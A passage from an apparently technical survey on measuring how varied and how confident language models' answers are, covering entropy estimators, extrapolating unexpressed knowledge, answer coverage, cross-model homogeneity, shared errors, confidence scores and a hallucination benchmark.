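| POTATO | Gemma 3 12B | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| POTATO | Phi 3.5 | 1.91 | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| BioASQ | Mistral 7B | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and Chao–Shen had a lower error than the plug-in estimate in every one. The hybrid's mean squared error was 31% to 64% lower than the plug-in estimate's, with the largest gains where the plug-in estimate was worst.

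The remaining errors are large. A mean squared error of 0.73 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.85 nats, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual in this research. That is more than the difference in entropy between complete agreement and an even split between two answers. The average errors for Gemma 3 on HotpotQA are much smaller, probably because the model nearly always gave the same answer, so there was little entropy to misjudge.

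The reference value is also questionable because it is a plug-in estimate, so it is too low for the same reason as the estimates from ten answers, though usually by less. If a model chose evenly among 200 answers, its true entropy would be 5.30 nats, but the plug-in estimate from 100 answers would average 4.29. McCabe and colleagues defend their choice by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each additional ten answers changed the estimated distribution very little. This is reassuring for models with a few common answers, but it is weaker evidence for models with many rare ones, because ten more answers can change the estimate only slightly even when many possible answers remain unseen.

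A reference that is too low makes the plug-in estimate look better than it is and can make a correct estimate look too high. The ten answers also appear to be the first ten of the same hundred, which would make all three methods look somewhat more accurate than an independent sample would. Neither problem is likely to reverse the ranking on BioASQ, where the differences are large, but the hybrid's advantage on HotpotQA is less certain.

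The hybrid estimate was clearly too high in a few cases. For Gemma 3 on POTATO, the average ratio of the hybrid estimate to the reference was slightly above 1, which McCabe and colleagues traced to three questions. In each, the model's 100 answers fell into only two categories, one of them extremely rare, and the rare one happened to appear among the first ten answers, as in the 99-to-1 case in the table above. The reference entropies were below 0.05, and the hybrid estimates were about ten times as high. A ratio exaggerates such errors when the reference is close to zero. The hybrid still had a lower mean squared error than the plug-in estimate on these questions overall.

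For a study with ten answers per question, plug-in entropy is a reasonable main result because anyone can recompute it from the counts, but the number of answers must then be the same for every model and question. The hybrid or Chao–Shen estimate is most useful as a check. If a comparison between two models reverses after the correction, ten answers were too few to support it. Reporting the number of singletons for each question also shows where more answers would help most.

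### Estimating knowledge that a model has not expressed

Researchers can use the same statistics to estimate how many facts a model would produce if someone kept asking. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. They also asked each model 3,000 times to list 50 human diseases. They then used the number of items that appeared once, twice and so on to estimate how many new items would appear in a sample 100 times as large.

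The starting point is an old formula for the number of new categories in a further tn answers:

U(t) = t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

Here f₂ is the number of categories that appear exactly twice, f₃ three times, and so on. The derivation assumes that the number of times a category appears in n answers follows the Poisson distribution for independent random events, with mean λ. The chance that the category is absent from these answers but present in the next tn is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λt)). Expanding 1 − e^(−λt) as a power series turns this into a sum of the chances of seeing the category exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the n answers, with weights t, −t², t³ and so on. Summing over all categories and replacing the expected counts with the observed ones gives the formula.

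For the moon counts, f₁ = 3, f₂ = 1 and f₅ = 1. With t = 1, the formula predicts 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 new moons in the next ten answers, which is plausible. With t = 2, it predicts 6 − 4 + 32 = 34 new moons in the next twenty answers, which is impossible. When t is greater than 1, its powers quickly magnify small chance variations in the counts.

Li and colleagues therefore use a *smoothed* version, which shrinks the later terms and drops all those beyond a cutoff of 6, 8 or 10. It found a large amount of unexpressed knowledge for some models:

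| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share already named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o had the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because the newer model had more training data.

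They tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, which is good evidence that the method works for moderate extrapolation. But the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, while the estimates in the table extrapolate by a factor of 100, to 60 million more theorem names.

Over that distance, the smoothed formula is still very sensitive to small changes in the counts. With a cutoff of 8, each theorem that appears once adds 7.7 to the estimate, each that appears twice subtracts 26, and each that appears four times subtracts 65. If 20 theorems appeared exactly four times, chance could easily change that number by four or five, which would change the estimated total by about 300, while the two ChatGPT models differ by only 125.

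Some of the published totals contradict each other. For DeepSeek-V3, Li and colleagues estimate 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical results of all kinds, a group that includes theorems, laws, lemmas and formulas. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures are 515 and 478. For Mistral 7B, they estimate 1,723 diseases of specific body parts but only 1,276 diseases in total.

In another of their experiments, the observed share differs between models mostly because the cutoff does. Models answered 340 biomedical questions, and each right answer gave the model credit for the subject keywords of the related documents. If every keyword appeared only once, the smoothed formula would put the observed share at 15% for a cutoff of 6, 12% for 8 and 10% for 10. The published shares are 15% for both models with a cutoff of 6, 12% to 14% for the six with a cutoff of 8, and 10% for the one with a cutoff of 10.

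The theorem totals also probably don't measure knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost certainly learned more than 201 theorems, and more than the much smaller Mistral 7B had, but it probably kept repeating the same familiar ones in response to this prompt. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists increased both the number of theorems and the estimated total, so the result depends on the prompt as well as the model. They also note that naming a theorem is different from understanding it. The total is better described as the number of correct names a model might eventually give in response to one particular prompt.

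Changing the prompts to bring out more facts avoids much of this extrapolation. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* compares several such strategies and finds that "Recursive Taxonomy" works best. Larger models consistently yielded more knowledge. Anyone can check the collected facts, but their number is only a lower limit on how many the model knows.

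## Comparing answers with the valid range and with other models

A model that splits its answers evenly between Titan and Enceladus has the same entropy as one that splits them evenly between two obscure moons. Entropy therefore can't show which valid answers a model leaves out, or whether other models give the same answers it does.

### Answer coverage

*Answer coverage* is the share of known valid answers that a model produces. If A is the list of valid answers and A′ is the set of answers the model gave, then

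answer coverage = |A ∩ A′| / |A|

The ten answers about Saturn included four valid moons, after excluding Europa. Against a list of 20 moons, answer coverage would be 4/20 = 0.20. The estimated sample coverage of the same answers was 0.70, so the model would mostly repeat earlier answers if asked again, even though it had named only a fifth of the list.

Kirsten and colleagues measured answer coverage for ten models, ranging from Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.2. Their main task combined six professions with six kinds of request, such as a short article, a poem or just a name. Each model answered each of the 36 prompts 100 times. GPT-4o identified the main person in each reply, and the researchers compared the names with Wikipedia's lists:

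| Profession | Names on the list | Names from all ten models | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |
| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |

Coverage percentages depend heavily on the length of the list. The models named almost as many poets as chemists, but coverage of poets was about a quarter as high because their list is nearly four times as long. The raw counts are more informative. About 6,000 replies on physicists named only 70 different people, and Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles.

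Wikipedia's lists of people, like its list of proofs about primes, are incomplete, so Kirsten and colleagues treat their coverage figures as upper bounds. But true coverage would be higher than measured if a model gave a larger share of the unlisted answers than of the listed ones. For example, a model that gives 10 of 50 listed answers and 15 of 50 unlisted ones has a measured coverage of 20% and a true coverage of 25%. That seems unlikely here, since the models favoured famous people, whom Wikipedia usually lists.

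A list can also include answers that don't fit the question. The prompts asked for *well-known* people, and many of the 4,983 composers are not well known, so the 2% figure makes the models look narrower than they are. No model ever named Hans Zimmer or John Williams, which is better evidence of narrowness.

### Four ways of asking

A model may be able to give many more answers than it gives by default. Kirsten and colleagues therefore compared four ways of collecting ten answers to the same prompt:

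| Way of asking | Procedure | Valid names per model, all 36 prompts | Valid names, all models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeats | Send the same prompt in ten new conversations | 30–85 | 227 |
| Repeated exclusion | Start a new conversation each time and list the earlier names as off limits | 102–150 | 275 |
| Follow-up turns | Stay in one conversation and keep asking for a different person | 113–159 | 511 |
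| Several at once | Ask for ten responses in one reply | 90–126 | 345 |

Over ten ordinary repeats of a prompt, Gemini 3 Flash gave an average of 1.9 valid names and Qwen 2.5 gave 4.0, with the other models in between. Raising Gemini 3 Flash's temperature to 1.5 changed the prose but made little difference to the number of valid names. For example, a piece about a chemist could still be about Antoine Lavoisier.

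Asking for alternatives raised the average number of valid names, over all models and prompts, from 2.9 with ten ordinary repeats to 7.8 with repeated exclusion and 8.2 with follow-up turns. Exclusion and follow-up turns did about equally well for a single model, but follow-up turns produced far more names across all ten models. Kirsten and colleagues explain that exclusion pushes different models through much the same sequence of less famous people.

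They also continued the exclusion method for 100 rounds to estimate how many different valid answers a model could produce. When asked simply to name a chemist, GPT-5.2 gave the same person in all 100 ordinary repeats but 76 different valid names under exclusion. The method is meant to approximate an upper limit, but it sometimes produced fewer valid answers than ordinary sampling. For stories about a poet, GPT-4o gave 21 valid names in ordinary repeats and only one under exclusion, perhaps because it began inventing characters.

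Pressing a model for new answers also produces wrong ones. Of the names Qwen 2.5 gave under exclusion, 71% were invalid for the profession, and it once offered Aristotle as a woman philosopher. Counting different names without checking them would overstate what the model knows. But the check could exclude some of the less familiar people the study was looking for. When a name was missing from Wikipedia's list, GPT-4o decided whether the person was well known, and it was instructed to reject anyone it didn't recognise. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the professions results by hand and found no errors, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem with rare names.

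In a second task, the models proved nine mathematical results, ten times each, and GPT-5, instructed to ignore correctness, sorted the proofs by strategy. The task therefore measured the variety of approaches attempted, which may exceed the variety of valid proofs. Models often repeated one strategy, but that strategy sometimes differed between models. For Fermat's little theorem, a basic result about prime numbers, the GPT models most often used Euler's theorem, while the Gemini models most often used induction. Measuring one model alone would not show that models with little variety of their own can still differ from one another.

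### Answer-choice surprisal

Parikh measures that difference with answer-choice surprisal, which compares a model's answers with those of other models. For an answer a,

s(a) = −log₂ [(count of a in F + 1) / (|F| + V)]

F contains every answer that the other models gave to the same prompt, and |F| is the number of answers in F. V is the number of different answers across F and the model's own answers. F excludes the model's own answers because a model that repeated a rare answer would otherwise make that answer look common. Adding 1 to each count keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer.

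Suppose seven other models each name a tree four times, and their 28 answers are oak 15 times, maple 7 times, and pine and birch 3 times each. If the model being scored also stays within these four trees, V is 4 and the denominator is 32. Oak then scores −log₂(16/32) = 1 bit, maple scores 2, and pine and birch score 3. If the model says yew instead, V is 5 and the score is −log₂(1/33) = 5.04 bits. These are the results for three possible models:

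| The model's four answers | Its own entropy (bits) | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, oak, oak, oak | 0 | 1.00 |
| Yew, yew, yew, yew | 0 | 5.04 |
| Oak, maple, pine, birch | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The model that always answers "yew" has the highest surprisal even though its answer never varies, while the model with the most variety gives no unusual answers. Real models can also repeat an unusual answer. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight attempts, where the usual answer was cheddar. It averaged 1.6 different answers in eight attempts, close to Claude Sonnet 5's 1.4, but its surprisal was 1.76 bits, compared with 1.19 for Sonnet 5.

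Surprisal was still correlated with the number of different answers across the census (0.85), since a model that varies more will give rare answers more often. Parikh therefore also scored each model on its most frequent answer alone. WizardLM-2 dropped from 3.04 bits to 1.95, so much of its apparent originality came from random variation. Claude Fable 5 stayed about the same, at 1.81.

Surprisal doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest score, 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers were given by no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand, and 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the other seven belonged to the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

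Similarity within a model and similarity between models can move in opposite directions. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models released from 2024 to 2026 using 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Similarity within a model changed significantly on 22 measures and rose on 17 of them, while similarity between models changed significantly on 21 and fell on 14. Many of these measures concern style, so models could become less alike on them and still give the same answer when asked to name a tree.

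### The One-Word Census

The October 2026 version of the census matches words exactly, which avoids the embedding thresholds that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute. It showed strong agreement among the answers of 105 models. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers pooled across models. The Sahara made up 99% of the answers for deserts, and quartz 98% for minerals. In the median category, the top answer had a 58% share. Answers varied most for virtues, where the top answer, honesty, had 23%.

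The 87 models from major laboratories agreed slightly more than the full group did, so small or unusual models don't explain the agreement. Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Models also gave similar answers when asked for something unusual. When Parikh asked an earlier group of 44 models for "an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian.

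Word frequency alone does not explain the models' choices. Parikh ranked the answers in each category by how often each word appears in ordinary text, and the models' top answer ranked first in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", yet it made up 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, their top answer would have made up 12% of responses on average, but it made up 63%.

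The test rules out overall word frequency as the main cause, but how often a word is used in a particular role could still matter. "Carrot" may well be the most common word in sentences that give an example of a vegetable, even if people write about potatoes more often.

### Where the shared answers come from

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it on example requests and replies, and later stages adjust it using preferences or rewards. Parikh gave the census prompts to versions of three openly released models saved after each stage. For OLMo 3.1 32B, average surprisal fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 2.15 by the end of training. Surprisal also fell most during supervised fine-tuning in the other two models, although one of them, Tülu 3, then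 moved slightly away from the common answers.

Part of this drop comes from base models learning to answer questions. To separate that from a change in preference, Parikh looked at the probabilities each base model gave to about six common answers per category. The census's top answer already ranked first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, so the preferences mostly existed before fine-tuning.

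Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion by controlling the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model to write metaphors, using 30 examples that avoided their five test topics. The model still preferred one comparison for each of four topics. Adding one example of the preferred comparison for each topic raised its share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and "time is a river" remained the favourite.

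They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared preference but not introduce one. That is too strong, because in another of their experiments five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it. "Serendipity", the most common reply to "Pick a word" in the census, may be another exception. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. The fine-tuning data included a simulated random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This suggests that those examples caused the change, but Parikh didn't test this by retraining the model without them.

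### Comparisons with people

Parikh found that models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. The human answers come from norms collected from US undergraduates around 2004. The students listed as many examples of each category as they could, and the comparison uses only the first one each student wrote. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Oak was the first tree listed by 31% of students and made up 95% of the models' answers. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of students but made up only 3 of 828 model answers.

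"Country" was the clearest exception. Two thirds of the students named the United States, and the models almost never did. A group of people from many countries would presumably have given more varied answers, so the choice of human group can change the result in either direction.

Each student also contributed one answer, while each model contributed eight. When Parikh gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, the gap remained. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer took 75% of models' votes and 34% of people's. This compares a group of models with a group of people, so it doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than one person would if asked the same question eight times.

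*Word association*, in which people give the first word that a cue brings to mind, shows a similar gap. According to *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), 100 people together gave 38.4 different first responses per cue on average. At temperature 1, a Mistral model gave 14.5, a Llama model 6.8 and a Qwen model 1.4. The less varied models generally gave associations more typical of people, so a model can match the most common human response well and still miss most of the human range.

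### Comparison with web search

One-word answers show little about the range of facts in longer replies. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied 27 models on 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. They sent 200 differently worded requests about each topic, used a language model to split the replies into single claims, and grouped claims that entailed each other. For comparison, they split and grouped the claims in up to 40 top Google results per topic in the same way.

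Their measure is Hill–Shannon diversity, the exponential of entropy, exp(H). It gives the number of equally common categories that would produce the same entropy. For the moon answers, e^1.36 is 3.9, so they are about as varied as an even choice among four moons. Doubling this number means doubling the variety, which isn't true of entropy.

Comparing equal numbers of claims would make a varied source look too similar to a narrow one, because a sample of the same size misses more of the varied source's claims. Wright and colleagues therefore reduced the samples to the same estimated coverage. Some search samples were already below that level, so search is probably more varied than they report.

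On average, the search results for a topic were as varied as a set of 3,110 equally common claims. This was 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, except in the Qwen family, and small models gave more varied answers than large ones. Giving a model search results to read also made its answers more varied.

Wright and colleagues suggest that large models narrow their answers because they memorise more. Small models may also give more varied answers because they make more mistakes. The measure counts different claims whether or not they are true, so ten invented dates for one event would count as ten claims. The same problem affects the comparison with search, since web pages contain errors too. Unlike answer coverage, the result doesn't show how much *valid* information a reader would miss.

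### Shared answers can be shared mistakes

Models often make the same mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

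*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this is more common between more accurate models. Multiple-choice questions make this more likely because they offer only a few wrong options. Even so, a wrong answer can have very low surprisal, and the only model that answers a question correctly can look like an outlier.

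### Is a narrow range of answers a fault?

Variety isn't useful when a question has only one right answer. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) contrast "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" with "Name one Spanish-speaking country", where different answers are useful. A mathematical problem can be solved by different methods, but the result should be the same. They warn that encouraging variety in the wrong place could lead a model to misrepresent history. Parikh notes that the narrowing effect of formats such as JSON does no harm when a task has a single correct value.

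A standard answer can be the best one even when many are valid. Someone who asks for a well-known chemist probably wants Marie Curie or Lavoisier, and a random choice from Wikipedia's 670 chemists would usually be a worse reply. A person who asks once also sees only one answer, however much the model's answers might vary over a hundred requests.

The main argument against narrow answers is that many users get the same ones. Kirsten and colleagues give the example of a class in which every student asks a model to write about a famous physicist and gets an essay on Einstein. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found a similar pattern in feedback on essays. Requests to elaborate, already common in teachers' comments at 18%, were more common in models' comments at 28%, while rarer kinds of feedback were even rarer in models' comments.

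Defaults can also reinforce assumptions about people. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and it usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the opening words used "his" for the nurse, the model sometimes still made the nurse female. Rios-Sialer argues that losing rare answers harms minorities first but also deprives everyone else of unfamiliar ideas.

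Users can recover many of the missing answers by asking for them, as the follow-up turns showed. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, likewise found that requesting several answers together or one after another gave more variety than independent samples, at similar quality. A narrow default is therefore fairly harmless for someone who knows there are alternatives, but it is a more serious problem for a student who has seen one proof and has no reason to suspect there are others.

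## Scoring confidence in a particular answer

Entropy describes all the answers a model might give to a question, but a user usually sees only one. The ten answers about Saturn's moons have an entropy of 1.36 nats whether the user receives "Titan", which came up five times, or "Europa", which came up once. A score for a single answer can distinguish Titan from Europa. One such score is −ln p, where p is the answer's share of the sample. It is 0.69 for Titan, 1.61 for Enceladus and 2.30 for Europa, and its average over the ten answers is the entropy. Rhea also scores 2.30 but is a correct answer, so a rare answer isn't necessarily wrong.

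Ilia and Aziz tested five scores for single answers alongside two kinds of entropy. For all five, a higher number means more confidence:

| Score | How to compute it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | Σ ln p(token) | Probability of every token in the answer |
| Length-normalised log-probability | (1/n) Σ ln p(token), for n tokens | The same |
| Agreement | Share of resampled answers that support this one | Text of several answers |
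| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model checks the answer | Probability of one token |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number or phrase | Text of one reply |

### Log-probability and length

The sequence log-probability is the logarithm of the probability of the exact answer, so it falls with length, as the string probabilities in weighted semantic entropy do. Suppose a model writes one answer of two tokens and another of four, and gives every token a probability of 0.8:

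| Token probabilities | Probability of the answer | Log-probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.41 | −0.89 | −0.22 |

The first score makes the longer answer look twice as uncertain, even though the model assigned the same probability to every token in both answers. Length normalisation removes this difference.

But normalising can also make an uncertain answer look more confident. If the model answers "Rhea" as a single token with probability 0.3, the normalised and unnormalised scores are both −1.20. If it writes "One moon of Saturn is Rhea", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first five words and 0.3 for "Rhea", the normalised score rises to −0.21 because the average now includes five predictable words, even though the model is no more certain of the moon's name.

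Both scores also depend on wording. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, while a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The probability of the shared meaning is 0.60 both times, but the score for "urgent review" drops by more than half.

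A reasoning model will probably assign probabilities close to 1 to the tokens of its final answer, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then.

Token probabilities are also worth checking against the answers the model gives. Mudgal (2026) reports in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models with up to about a billion parameters were almost perfectly certain of every token, right or wrong, in 32 of 35 combinations of model and question set. In one example, a model chose option D with a token entropy of zero, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D really had a probability above 0.999, the chance of three or more other answers in five samples would be about one in a hundred million. The entropy and the samples can't describe the same answer distribution, so the finding is only weak evidence against using token probabilities to measure confidence.

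### Agreement with resampled answers

Measuring agreement between sampled answers requires only their text, so it works with any model, but scoring one answer takes several extra requests. Agreement estimates the probability of the answer's whole category rather than the probability of one wording.

An answer shouldn't count as support for itself. Comparing "Europa" with all ten moon answers, including itself, gives an agreement of 0.1 even though none of the other nine matches it. Scoring a separate eleventh answer against the ten avoids this.

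Ilia and Aziz use a looser rule, which counts the resampled answers that don't *contradict* the answer being scored. Titan and Rhea can both be moons of Saturn, so a valid answer doesn't lose support when the model also gives other valid answers. An incorrect answer such as Europa might not lose support either, since "Titan is a moon of Saturn" doesn't contradict "Europa is a moon of Saturn".

Like entropy, agreement misses errors that the model repeats. In Mudgal's tests, Gemma 3 1B gave highly consistent answers across five samples, although it got 35% to 60% of the questions wrong, depending on the question set.

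### Asking the model to check its answer

To compute P(True), a researcher shows the model the question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next token. Ilia and Aziz credit the method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022).

Some of the probability may go to other tokens, such as "Yes". If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.20, the raw score is 0.60, but "True" has 75% of their combined probability. A study can use either score if it does so consistently. If a service doesn't provide token probabilities, researchers can repeat the check and count how often the model replies "True", though this takes more requests.

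P(True) can separate rare answers from wrong ones. A model asked to name a moon of Saturn might answer Rhea only once in ten attempts, but still assign a very high probability to that answer being true. The weakness is that the same model produces and evaluates the answer. If it gave an answer because its training text contained a false claim, it will probably rate that answer as true.

### Confidence in words or numbers

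The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase such as "fairly sure". Phrases need a rule for converting them to numbers, and choosing that rule requires another judgment.

When a model writes that it is 70% confident, the figure is generated text like the rest of the reply, not the probability of any token. Dixon points out that it may reflect rounding or the way a model follows instructions. It can also change between runs. For example, a model could write "70%" in nine runs out of ten and "95%" in the other.

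None of the five scores is reliably the best. Ilia and Aziz compared them with two kinds of entropy, using human judgments of correctness to rank all seven measures by AUROC for 12 combinations of model and question set. Agreement, P(True) and stated confidence each came first three times, the length-normalised log-probability twice, and the raw log-probability once. Neither kind of entropy came first, and entropy without grouping by meaning came last nine times. This supports scoring the particular answer, rather than using entropy, when the aim is to judge that answer.

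The ranking also depended on the model. On TriviaQA, agreement was the best measure for both Qwen models and the worst for both Llama models. Each combination had only 100 questions, so some of the rankings were probably due to chance. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters. Anyone choosing a score for a current model would benefit from testing several on questions with known answers.

### Training a model to state its confidence

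Without special training, stated confidence can be close to useless. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B how likely its answers to factual questions were to be wrong, and its numbers separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than a coin flip. They then trained the model to give better numbers:

1. They sampled several answers to each training question at temperature 1 and computed an entropy, s, from the similarities between the answers' embeddings. The formula is the eigenvalue formula that Kernel Language Entropy uses.
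2. They converted this entropy into a probability of error, u = 1/(1 + e^−(As + B)). They chose A and B to fit separate answers that GPT-4o-mini had marked right or wrong.
3. They gave the model a question with its own finished answer, had it reason about its uncertainty, and had it state a probability of error, v. Reinforcement learning then rewarded numbers close to the target. The reward was 1 − max(0.05, |v − u|), so any number within 0.05 of the target earned the maximum.

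Because the answer is already finished when the model states its confidence, this training doesn't affect the answers. The trained model also generates only one extra reply per question rather than a batch of samples.

For comparison, they trained a second version with a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (v − z)², where z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They tested both versions on new factual questions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not part of the training. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated and actual error rates:

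| Version | Calibration error, facts | AUROC, facts | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy reward | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

Both rewards helped greatly on factual questions, but only the entropy reward improved calibration on mathematics. Even there, the AUROC was a modest 0.67. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and assigns every answer a 10% chance of error, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is only 0.5.

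The entropy target is also less suited to judging a particular answer, because it is based on the whole sample and so is the same for a model's most common answer and its rarest. When the model keeps repeating a wrong answer, the entropy is low, and training rewards the model for being confident. The Brier reward uses the correctness of each answer, which may be why it did slightly better on AUROC for factual questions. Jenane and colleagues trained only this one fairly old model, so it is unclear how much current models would gain.

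### Reading confidence from word probabilities

Dixon calibrates the probabilities of the model's words without changing the model. The researcher first lists the possible conclusions, such as "urgent" and "routine", and the phrases that express each one. The researcher then adds up the phrase probabilities for each conclusion, keeping a remainder for phrases that fit none. A formula fitted on cases with known reference probabilities converts these totals into calibrated probabilities. In the medical example, a total of 0.60 for the urgent phrases might become 0.51.

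Dixon tested this on two language models, using market reports compiled from Federal Reserve data and simulated cases with exactly known probabilities. Word probabilities did better than the numerical confidence the same model printed, and after calibration they recovered the reference probabilities on new cases. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the results little, but the order of the evidence still affected them.

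The method suits problems with a short list of possible conclusions. It would be hard to use on an open question, such as someone's birthday, because the researcher would have to list every possible answer and find reference probabilities for calibration.

### Declining to answer

A model may also abstain by replying "I don't know." Abstention can be observed in a single reply without a formula, but it gives a yes-or-no signal instead of a graded score. It can also be unclear whether the model lacks the fact or has it and is following an instruction to be cautious.

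How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns nothing. An answer with a probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so the model should give it only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.9 when λ is 9.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and models answered from memory, without search. The prompt told them to answer only if confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong. It didn't specify how confident they should be, so two models with the same knowledge could use different thresholds for abstaining.

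A grading model sorts the replies into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" is partly right. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 20/40 = 50%. But only 20 of the 80 answers it gave were wrong, so a user who receives an answer faces a 25% chance of error.

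The company that runs the benchmark, Artificial Analysis, published the following September figures in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Model | Effort setting | Benchmark version | Month (2026) | Right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 1 | September | 50% | 15% |
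| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 1 | September | 63% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 1.1 | October | 48% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 1.1 | October | 58% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 1.1 | October | – | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 1.1 | October | – | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 1.1 | November | – | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 1.1 | November | – | 59% |

The version of the benchmark matters. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% within a month, most likely because of these changes, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. The effort setting may matter too. On the results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

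Even on the same version, each model's rate covers a different subset of questions, because it leaves out those the model got right. If the model with 60 right answers learns the answers to 10 questions it used to decline, it will have 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined. Its rate will rise from 50% to 67%, although it makes no new mistakes.

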